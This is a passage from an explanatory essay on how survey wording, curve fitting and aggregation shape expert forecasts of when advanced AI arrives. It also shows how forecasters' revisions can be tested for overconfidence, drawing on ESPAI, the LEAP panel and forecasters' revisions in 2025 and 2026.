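| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Adamczewski argues that these can legitimately be treated as one question in two wordings, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. He combines the answers into a single forecast, which, with some other changes to the analysis, gives a 50% chance by 2073. His reason is partly practical. Among 20 works citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported a date for either milestone. All seven gave the HLMI date, but only one also gave the FAOL date, which was 69 years later.

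Grace and colleagues also find the gap surprising, but give several reasons why respondents may have interpreted the two questions differently. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and one asking for a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. When the survey team tested the questions, some people's comments suggested that they thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers.

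The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap. A researcher whose beliefs matched the median quantile answers would give HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years if nothing disrupts science, but FAOL only a 10% chance within 40 years. If she regarded the two as the same event, her chance of FAOL within 40 years would have to be at least 50% times the chance that science escapes disruption for the first 20. For that chance to be as low as 10%, she would have to be at least 80% sure of a disaster for science within 20 years, and there is no sign that AI researchers are that pessimistic.

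The questions about particular jobs are a more plausible cause. Respondents who have just tried to name the last job that machines will learn to do have a difficult case in mind when they reach the FAOL question, while those who read about "every task" may think of tasks in general. That could make the FAOL answers better considered, because the definition depends on the hardest job. It could equally make them too late, if respondents anchor on the date they have just given for that job. Changing the question order for a random group would help separate the effect of order from that of the word "occupation".

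The wording also changes the shape of the forecast. In the median quantile answers, the 10% and 90% points for HLMI are 5 and 50 years, a factor of ten apart. For FAOL they are 40 and 100 years, a factor of 2.5. The FAOL range is wider in years (60 versus 45) but narrower in proportion, even though most people would say they know less about the more distant event.

Adamczewski has the better case on the definitions alone, but a forecast is about what the forecaster pictured, and Grace and colleagues have the better case on what respondents probably pictured. Combining answers to the two wordings gives one convenient date, 2073, but no respondent answered a question for which that was the natural answer. Adamczewski replies to this kind of objection that Grace and colleagues already combine quantile and probability answers, so anyone who rejects combining different wordings on principle should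 also reject the published 2047.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Because ESPAI assigns question wordings at random, researchers can measure their effects. When a survey uses only one version of a question, people can argue about the wording but can't measure its effect, as happened with the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as a group of 339 experts who give monthly forecasts.

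One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average prediction was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid.

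The institute first reported these figures as the chance of each scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", because she expects a confusing mixture of fast and slow progress. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects no one to, so on average he also predicts 23%. Only the second panellist thinks there is a good chance of unmistakably rapid progress, but their answers are the same.

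A co-author of the report defended the design in the discussion below Bouchard's post. Nobody can objectively score a forecast that progress will be "rapid", but the institute can count a later vote by the panel and reward the forecasters who predicted it accurately. That is a real advantage, but the design also confused at least one respondent, who admitted misreading the question and withdrew most of an earlier claim that people should change their views because of the results. The institute has since corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

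Bouchard's other objection, still unresolved, is that the question offers nothing below the slow scenario, which Bouchard considers a very ambitious forecast for 2030. A panellist who expects AI to stagnate has to give the same answer, "slow", as one who expects steady improvement, and the three descriptions may lead all panellists to think that at least this much progress is normal. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that "best match" also covers anything slower. He argued that panellists can't have considered the slow scenario ambitious, because they gave it only 28%, and that a strong wording effect should make these answers inconsistent with answers to the survey's other questions. The report's author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

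Bouchard answered that the 28% can't show whether the wording mattered. If panellists had given the slow scenario 95%, someone could have taken that as proof that they had seen past the wording, so either result would have seemed reassuring. Bouchard is right. In ESPAI, asking about occupations added 69 years, which nobody could have guessed from the HLMI answers alone. In laboratory studies, people's answers also lean towards an even split between whatever options they see, which is the kind of effect Bouchard suspects. Replacing the rapid scenario with one in which AI barely improves would probably have lowered the average forecast, though the size of the change is unknown and could be very small among experts with settled views. The report's author said that LEAP includes tests of wording and would publish more about them.

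### Percentages or odds

The most extreme wording effect in this area comes from a public survey on human extinction that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. When college graduates gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. The institute then showed respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

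The examples and the odds changed at the same time, so the result doesn't show which had the larger effect. It also doesn't show which answer was better. Percentages may draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, but a list of very rare events may draw them towards tiny chances just as strongly. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers would be less susceptible because they know the subject and are trained in mathematics.

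In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, the median answer to several of ESPAI's extinction questions. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI give figures similar to or higher than those of researchers who haven't, although they have had more time to notice if their numbers were absurd. The second argument is stronger, because the first assumes that people have a figure in mind before they see the question, and a 750,000-fold difference suggests that many members of the public had none.

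For forecasts of dates, this effect would matter little near the middle of the curve, because "50%" and "1 in 2" are equally familiar. It could matter a good deal at the early end. At least half of respondents to ESPAI's probability question about FAOL gave it a 0% chance within ten years. Some may have meant 1 in 300 and others 1 in 30 million, but both appear as 0%.

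## How curve fitting and averaging change the published spread

Researchers answering ESPAI's date questions gave three numbers for each milestone, without seeing a curve. Analysts later fitted a curve to each person's numbers and averaged those curves to produce the published one. Both steps can change the spread, so the width of the published curve doesn't show how sure any one researcher was.

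### Fitting a curve to three answers

In December 2026, the kitchen robot forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 24. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to answers like these. Its cumulative curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, climbs, and levels off towards 100%. The curve is determined by two numbers, called parameters, one of which sets its shape while the other stretches it over a longer or shorter period.

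A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two of a forecaster's answers but usually not all three. A curve through the forecaster's 10% and 50% points reaches 90% after about 20 years, instead of the 24 she gave. It reaches about 95% by the end of 2050, leaving about a 5% chance of a later date, half of what she gave. The median answers for the 10%, 50% and 90% points for HLMI (5, 20 and 50 years) happen to fit a gamma curve much better, since a curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years.

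When no gamma curve fits all three answers, the software picks the one with the smallest total error. Grace and colleagues measured error by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the height of the curve. Adamczewski found that this sometimes produces a curve that matches two answers but is far from the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later date from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Under squared error, this is no worse than turning 50% into 60%, because both are misses of about ten percentage points.

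Adamczewski recommends a different measure of error, the log loss, which is −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)] for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q. Fitting a stated 90% as 99.98% raises the log loss above its minimum by about 26 times as much as fitting a stated 50% as 60%. He also designed "flexible" curves that pass exactly through all three points.

Neither change has much effect on the combined curve. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. Part of the reason must be that the combined curve averages probabilities, and the error in his example moves one person's probability by only ten points. If 15% of respondents had the same error in the same year, the average would rise by 1.5 points.

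The fit matters much more when judging individual forecasters. If the milestone in that example took more than 150 years, the fitted curve would make the respondent look absurdly overconfident, even though their original answer had allowed for it.

Fitting a curve also fills in values that the survey didn't ask about. The HLMI probability questions stopped at 40 years, where the median answer was only 50%. A gamma curve through the median answers for 10 and 40 years reaches 90% after about 105 years, a figure that comes entirely from the shape of the curve. The curve also has to approach 100% eventually, like any ordinary probability distribution, so it can't represent a belief that the milestone may never arrive.

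### Averaging adds disagreement to the spread

Grace and colleagues combine the fitted curves by averaging their heights in each year, a method that statisticians call a linear pool. The result is a pooled forecast, whose spread includes the disagreement between people as well as each person's own uncertainty:

variance of the pool = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

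Suppose one expert's 80% interval is 2028 to 2032, another's is 2045 to 2055, and both forecasts are normal curves. Their standard deviations are about 1.6 and 3.9 years, so their variances average 8.8. Their centres, 2030 and 2050, are each ten years from the midpoint, which adds 10², or 100, to the variance when the two curves are averaged. The averaged curve's variance is therefore 108.8 and its standard deviation is about 10.4 years, far larger than either expert's. Its 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2053.

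Averaging can give a range of roughly the right width even when the individual ranges are too narrow. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields with known answers. Only 26% of the experts passed a statistical test of calibration, but the equally weighted pools of their answers failed it in only two studies. Most studies had fewer than 15 such questions, so passing is weak evidence of good calibration, though most individual experts failed on the same questions.

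Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a linear pool of differing, calibrated forecasts is too wide. Each forecast already allows for its own errors, and pooling adds the disagreement between forecasts. The published HLMI curve could therefore be too wide if AI researchers are well calibrated, and about right if they are overconfident.

Statisticians have formulas that correct the width of a pooled forecast. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies one of them, the beta-transformed pool, to forecasts of when a weather event will happen. But an analyst has to estimate the formula's settings from past forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for HLMI.

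Disagreement among experts also can't reveal a mistake they all share. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the true values fell within experts' distributions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation in that position, and differences between experts accounted for less than 2%. The experts tended to err in the same direction on a given question. If AI researchers all misjudge the pace of progress in the same way, averaging their curves won't widen the forecast enough to cover the error.

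Murphy and colleagues measured how much disagreement contributes to the spread of forecasts by LEAP's experts. They fitted a distribution to each expert's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, pooled the distributions and split the variance using the formula above. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a typical expert's distribution was about 70% as wide as the pooled one. Readers who treat the pooled forecast as a typical expert's belief will therefore think the experts are less sure than they are.

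The even split may not hold for HLMI, because many of LEAP's questions ask for an amount in a fixed year, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, rather than an arrival date. The researchers also had to guess the shape of each distribution outside its middle half.

### Medians leave most of the disagreement out

Adamczewski combines the curves by taking the median probability in each year instead of the mean. Suppose five experts put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2060 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 95%, and the chance by 2100 at 20%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%. The mean rises from 34% to 77%, while the median rises from 10% to 95%. For every ESPAI milestone he plotted, the median curve was steeper than the mean curve, which made the combined forecast look more confident.

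If everyone's curve had the same shape but a different centre, the median curve would be exactly as wide as one person's, however far apart the centres were. The published curve would be just as overconfident as the individual forecasts.

Averaging dates instead of probabilities has a similar effect. For the two experts above, the average of the 10% points is mid-2036 and the average of the 90% points is mid-2043. The combined 80% interval is only seven years wide and contains neither expert's central date. Cooke found that averages of quantiles failed the calibration test in 28 of the 49 studies, while averages of probabilities failed it in two.

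Those results don't test medians directly, but they are a reason to prefer the mean of probabilities when individuals may be overconfident. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose the median because it gives the same curve whether he combines years or probabilities.

A few enormous answers can also distort an average of dates. In the quantile answers, the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 1,310 years, while the median was 20 years. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that very large errors are common enough in expert forecasts that an average may not stabilize as more experts are added.

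*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) also uses medians to report LEAP's forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which it defines roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement among experts.

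It also assumes that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% turns the three probabilities into roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the date by which such AI has an even chance of existing is later than 2050.

### Two curves from one survey

Adamczewski's preferred curve for the 2023 ESPAI survey looks very different from the published HLMI curve:

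| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The later 50% date comes almost entirely from merging the FAOL forecasts with the HLMI forecasts. When Adamczewski applies his own methods to HLMI alone, the date stays close to 2047.

His curve is narrower, with 55 years between the 20% and 80% points instead of 79, because he took the median rather than the mean. Merging in FAOL would almost certainly have widened a mean curve, since the mean curve for FAOL alone runs from 2051 at 20% to 2843 at 80%, but taking the median more than offsets this. The median therefore makes the forecast look more certain, an effect that comparing only the two 50% dates would not reveal.

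### Answers of 0% and 100%

The mean of probabilities barely changes when one expert's small probability becomes much smaller. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the mean is 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds of all n experts together and takes the nth root. Converted back to a probability, it falls from 3.2% to 1.0% in this example.

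That method breaks down when someone answers 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined probability 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and having both leaves it undefined. Such answers are common in ESPAI, where more than a quarter of those asked about 2073 gave a 100% chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by then.

An analyst can get around this by capping extreme answers at limits such as 1% and 99%, but the choice of limits strongly affects the result. For HLMI and FAOL, Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. The ordinary mean therefore heavily discounts extreme answers. That is sensible if those answers are overconfident or rounded, but it wastes information if the people who gave them had good reasons.

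Extreme answers also make curve fitting harder. After it starts, a gamma curve is never exactly 0% or 100%. If someone answers 0% for all three periods, any curve that rises late enough fits almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50% in two centuries or in two thousand years.

### What the shaded band shows

The shaded 95% band around the published curve shows how much the average might have changed if different researchers had answered. It is easy to mistake for the experts' uncertainty about the date. Grace and colleagues produce the band by bootstrapping. They draw respondents at random from the survey, allowing repeats, until they have a new sample of the original size. Then they recalculate the average curve and repeat the process many times.

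A larger survey makes this band narrower even if nobody becomes more certain. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many participants as the 2022 survey, which should roughly halve the width of the band. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 band is narrower because the sample is larger, not because the forecasts converged.

A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Adamczewski shades the middle half instead. On his merged curve, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. This shows the disagreement much better, but it doesn't show whether the experts' own ranges were wide enough.

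### Giving some experts more weight

An analyst could give more weight to the experts who judge their own uncertainty best. The best-known way to do this is Cooke's Classical Model. Experts first answer calibration questions, usually by giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The analyst knows the true values, but the experts don't. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above the 95% quantile.

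A statistical test gives each expert a calibration score for how well the results match these percentages. The analyst multiplies it by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower distributions. The product is the expert's weight in the pool, except that experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies, judged by the method's own measure of success. In the 49 studies that Cooke examined, the performance-weighted pools failed the calibration test in three studies and the equally weighted pools in two, but the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative. Both comparisons used the same questions that had set the weights.

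The choice of weights also affects the accuracy of the central forecast. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared several methods against a baseline that combined only the experts' medians. Taking the median of an equally weighted pool of the experts' distributions improved forecasts by 46%, and using performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the benefit therefore came from pooling whole distributions, which doesn't require calibration questions.

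One objection is that the usual ten or so calibration questions can't reliably identify the best experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Calibration questions can also depend on the same underlying cause, so one surprise, such as a worldwide rise in violence, can make a well-calibrated expert look bad on many questions at once. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined three studies on political violence, terrorism, and oil and economic growth. Their 18 to 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

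In Calleo's simulations, the usual version of the method, which has a cut-off, put almost all the weight on one or two experts and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Without the cut-off, the weighted pools had errors 13% to 19% smaller than the equally weighted ones. Weighting experts moderately by their calibration scores may therefore work better than trying to select the best ones.

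Both objections apply strongly to AI forecasts. Because AI milestones tend to be reached around the same time, a single leap in progress could make the boldest forecasters look like the best calibrated. ESPAI also asked each person about only four narrow tasks, which is far too few for a useful score. LEAP's monthly surveys could eventually collect enough answers, though people who score well on near-term questions may not forecast HLMI well.

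### Widening the ranges afterwards

An analyst who thinks that everyone's ranges are too narrow can widen them all. Suppose the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years came from someone whose intervals were 60% of the proper size. Dividing the distance from the centre to each end by 0.6 would put the lower end five years *before* the survey. Working in ratios, as Gelman did, avoids this problem:

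- new lower end = 20 ÷ (20/5)^(1/0.6) ≈ 2 years
- new upper end = 20 × (50/20)^(1/0.6) ≈ 92 years

The corrected 80% range is about 2 to 92 years, instead of 5 to 50. The 60% figure comes from laboratory research and is roughly what Soll and Klayman's hit rate for separate bounds implies. If the exponent is 2.3, the multiplier from their invention-year questions, instead of 1/0.6, the range becomes about ten months to 165 years. Nobody knows which multiplier suits AI researchers, or whether a multiplier measured in years should apply to ratios.

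The correction for individual overconfidence should also be applied to each forecaster's curve before pooling, because the published curve includes disagreement between forecasters, which the correction shouldn't increase. Suppose half of a pool's variance comes from individual uncertainty, as in LEAP, and everyone's curve is 60% as wide as it should be. Multiplying the width of each curve by 1.67 corrects this and makes the pooled curve about 37% wider. Applying that multiplier to the pooled curve would make it 67% wider.

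Forecasters with many past results can use them to estimate their own correction instead of borrowing one. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this kind of adjustment improved the scores of AI forecasting bots, which had already answered many questions with known outcomes.

Widening a forecast does not correct a wrong median. In the HLMI example, the median remains 20 years, so the widened forecast still gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2043, but the median answer to the probability question for that year was 30%.

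## Testing for overconfidence before the predicted dates arrive

It may take decades to find out how many forecasters' ranges for HLMI contained the right answer, but some signs of overconfidence show up sooner. Forecasters may give ranges that contradict each other, or they may revise their forecasts more than their stated probabilities imply they should.

### Ranges that can't all be right

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers of his website roughly 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. For half of the questions, readers gave the probability of an event, and for the other half they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Anyone could take part and answer as few questions as they liked.

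Carlini looked at the ranges a few months later, in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), long before he could score them. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest, so a range of 0% to 100% was certain to contain the answer. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer could fall within more than half of them.

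An incompatibility test can reveal overconfidence before the result is known. Suppose four readers give ranges of 40–60%, 50–75%, 80–90% and 85–99%, and each is 90% sure the result will fall inside their range. A result of 55% or 87% falls inside two ranges, but no result falls inside three, so the hit rate can't exceed 50%.

One such question doesn't prove that people are overconfident. If everyone's 90% ranges are the right width, 10% of them will miss on average over many questions. At least half of the ranges can then miss on no more than a fifth of the questions, because half of a fifth is already 10%. Carlini found consistent overconfidence across all the questions, which would be hard to explain if the readers were well calibrated. But this is weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would provide, because someone pessimistic about AI in programming contests is probably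 pessimistic about it elsewhere too.

Some readers may also have had different contests in mind, which would make their ranges conflict even if nobody was overconfident. The participants were readers of a technical blog who chose to take a quiz, so the result may not apply to the researchers who answer ESPAI. The participants also answered plain range questions, the format that tends to produce the narrowest ranges in laboratory studies.

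The test can't detect overconfidence that everyone shares. If a hundred forecasters all say they are 90% sure that the kitchen robot will arrive between 2030 and 2032, their ranges are compatible but may all be wrong. The test also can't identify who is too sure when ranges conflict. Carlini suspects overconfidence on both sides, among those who expect AI to put everyone out of work soon and those who think language models will never be useful.

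### What the HLMI intervals can show

In the 2023 ESPAI round, the median answers to the quantile questions were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 50 years for a 90% chance. At least half of the respondents' 80% intervals therefore began 5 or more years after the survey, and at least half ended within 50 years of it. If HLMI arrives before October 2028 or after October 2073, at least half of the intervals will have missed it.

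For dates between the two medians, the medians show almost nothing about how many respondents would be right. Suppose 50 of 101 respondents give an interval of 4 to 10 years, one gives 5 to 50, and the other 50 give 30 to 60. The medians are 5 and 50 years, as in the survey, but if HLMI arrives after 20 years, only one person is right. If all 101 had answered "5 to 50 years", the medians would be the same and everyone would be right. To run Carlini's test properly, an analyst would have to count how many of the individual intervals contain each future year. If no year fell inside at least 80% of the intervals, the group couldn't reach an 80% hit rate no matter when HLMI arrived.

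Even an arrival in 2027 wouldn't prove the respondents overconfident, since the median respondent gave a 10% chance of arrival within five years. If the respondents' 80% intervals were the right width, at least half of the intervals could still miss the true answer on as many as two questions in five.

A large number of respondents doesn't make up for having only one event to check their forecasts against, as with the finance chiefs who all forecast the same stock market return. If everyone gave the same well-calibrated interval for HLMI, the hit rate would be either 0% or 100%.

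### How much a forecast should move

Forecasters who answer the same question repeatedly provide another kind of evidence. The kitchen robot forecaster's curve gives about a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2033. By then, her probability will be either 100% or 0%. If 30% is the right figure now, the squared difference between 30% and that final value will average 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. For any starting probability p, the average is p(1 − p).

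She will probably get there in several steps. If she is consistent, she can't expect the next piece of news to raise her probability on average, because then she should raise it today. Her steps therefore neither reinforce nor cancel each other on average, so their squares also add up to an average of 0.21, however many steps there are. The economists Augenblick and Rabin turned this rule into a test of rational updating in 2021.

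Suppose she moves from 30% to 50% next year. The squared change is 0.2² = 0.04, about a fifth of the 0.21 she should have expected in total. But the 0.21 is an average, so the amount she should still expect isn't necessarily the remaining 0.17. At 50% she is less certain than before, and should expect another 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Had she fallen to 10% instead, the squared change would also have been 0.04, but she should expect only another 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If both moves were equally likely, the average of 0.25 and 0.09 would be 0.17, and the average total would be 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21.

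Overprecision can show up as forecasts that move too much, because people who start out very sure should expect to change their forecasts very little. Someone who starts at 5% should expect the squares of her changes to add up to about 0.05. If she moves to 40%, back to 10% and then up to 60%, they add up to 0.46, more than nine times as much. Bad luck could explain one such record. If many forecasts look like this, the forecasters either start out too sure or overreact to news, and the total alone doesn't show which.

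Random noise also adds movement. If each of two answers contains an unrelated error of about 10 percentage points, the squared difference between them will average about 0.02 even if the person's opinion hasn't changed. Measuring movement won't expose stubborn forecasters until the answer is known, because someone who says 1% every year and ignores all the evidence shows no movement.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, which can move even when nothing surprising happens. If the kitchen robot hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the forecaster has to remove the 10% chance she gave to its arriving by then. Her probability that it arrives by 2036 falls from 50% to about 44%, and her median date shifts later by about two years.

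### Thirteen years in one year

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the published 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. To apply the revision test, we need the probability for the same calendar year in both rounds. The probability of HLMI by 2047 was 50% in the 2023 round and must have been lower in the 2022 round, where it didn't reach 50% until 2060.

The 2023 curve reached 20% after 8 years and 50% after 24. If the 2022 curve had the same proportions, its probability of HLMI by 2047 was about 35%. Moving from 35% to 50% is a squared change of about 0.02, a tenth of the total of 0.23 that a consistent forecaster starting at 35% should expect before 2047. That is fast for one year out of twenty-five, but hardly suspicious. The change would have exceeded the expected total only if the 2022 probability had been below about 15%.

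Experts also had real news to respond to between the two surveys, since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on changing forecasts, says the launch led many experts to expect advanced AI much sooner.

But the rule describes how one person's beliefs should change, and the two rounds mostly questioned different people. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many participants, so about three quarters or more of them can't have taken part in 2022. Some of the 13-year shift could come from the change in who answered. Even if the same people had answered both times, their individual changes could cancel out in the average. If one researcher moves from 30% to 50% and another from 50% to 30%, the average stays at 40%.

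Zhang and colleagues asked the same 49 people about HLMI in 2016 and 2019, so changes in who responded don't affect the comparison. The published analysis tests whether their forecasts moved in a common direction, and the result depended on the question format. It doesn't measure how far each person's forecast moved. That would require calculating each respondent's chance of HLMI by the same calendar year in both surveys, which isn't simple because "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first survey and by 2039 in the second. The 2019 definition of HLMI was also slightly easier to meet. With only two answers per person, it would be hard to separate changes of opinion from noise.

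### The same panel, nine months apart

In spring 2026, the expert panel LEAP repeated one of its questions for the first time. The question, first asked in summer 2025, was how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Members divided their probability among the levels of a scale of technological importance, where level 7 is the technology of a decade, level 8 of a century and level 9 of a millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) who took part both times.

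| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts moved much more than these averages, which only edged upwards. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The average squared change must therefore have been above 0.26, compared with only 0.04 for the square of the experts' average change.

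For a quantity like this one, a consistent forecaster should expect the squared changes in her forecast to add up to the variance of her distribution. The experts' average distribution in 2026 put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9, 11% on level 10 and the rest lower, which implies a variance of roughly 1.2. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounts for about half of the variation across the panel's questions. If that holds here, a typical expert should have expected a total squared movement of about 0.6 by 2040. At least two fifths of that movement happened in the first nine months.

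That looks like too much movement, but the calculation is rough, and noise could account for most of it. Random errors of a third of a level in each answer would add about 0.22 even if nobody changed their mind. Errors of that size are plausible when people have to judge whether AI will matter more than electricity. Plenty of AI news also came out between the two surveys. Asking some members the same question again after two weeks, when little has changed, would show how much of the movement is noise.

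The result concerns AI's impact and may not apply to dates. The panel's question about artificial general intelligence was new in the spring 2026 survey, so there is no earlier answer to compare with the median of 2050.

### News or a late correction

A few forecasters publish revisions with their reasons. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming in 2027. By early 2026, Antena 3 reported, they expected this in the early 2030s. That comparison overstates the change, because 2027 had been their single most likely year, and Kokotajlo said that their estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so comparing one with the other can suggest a revision even if the forecast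 hasn't changed.

In spring 2026 the forecasts moved the other way, toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved the dates only slightly earlier.

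Consistent forecasters can't know in advance which way they will revise their forecasts, so over the years they should move in both directions. The reasons for a revision reveal more about overconfidence than its direction does. Kokotajlo and colleagues had new evidence, because results from new models showed that the length of programming tasks AI could complete was still growing quickly. But they also reanalysed data they already had, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to manage, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. Although the model was new, the three-year requirement had always been a judgement, and his earlier distribution should have allowed for its being wrong.

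In November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier within weeks of each other. One was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. One of his reasons is that an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Another is a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that progress on well-defined tasks at the AI company Anthropic was twice as fast as a year before.

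The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks many of them should have come months earlier. He asks why people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own progress. This criticism seems at least partly fair for the METR report, since Patel himself cites figures both companies had released in September. It is less convincing for the mathematics, because the result he emphasises was only about a month old.

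If Zvi is right, the revision test could miss the problem. A slow forecaster who should have jumped from 30% to 50% may instead rise by 5 points at a time. The squares of her four steps add up to 0.01, compared with 0.04 for a single jump, so she seems to move too little rather than too much. A run of revisions in the same direction is the warning sign, because a reader could have predicted the later ones from the first few.

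One large revision is not enough to show that Patel was previously overconfident. Suppose his words amounted to a 20% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 at the start of the year, and 60% in November. The squared change is 0.16, which equals the total squared change a consistent forecaster starting at 20% should expect over the entire period. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 20% would reach 60% at some point in up to a third of cases, because the event happens in 60% of the cases where she gets that high, and a third of 60% is 20%. According to the notes of the Limitless Podcast, Patel earlier gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, but that figure can't replace these invented numbers because it covers a different milestone and a later year.

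### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

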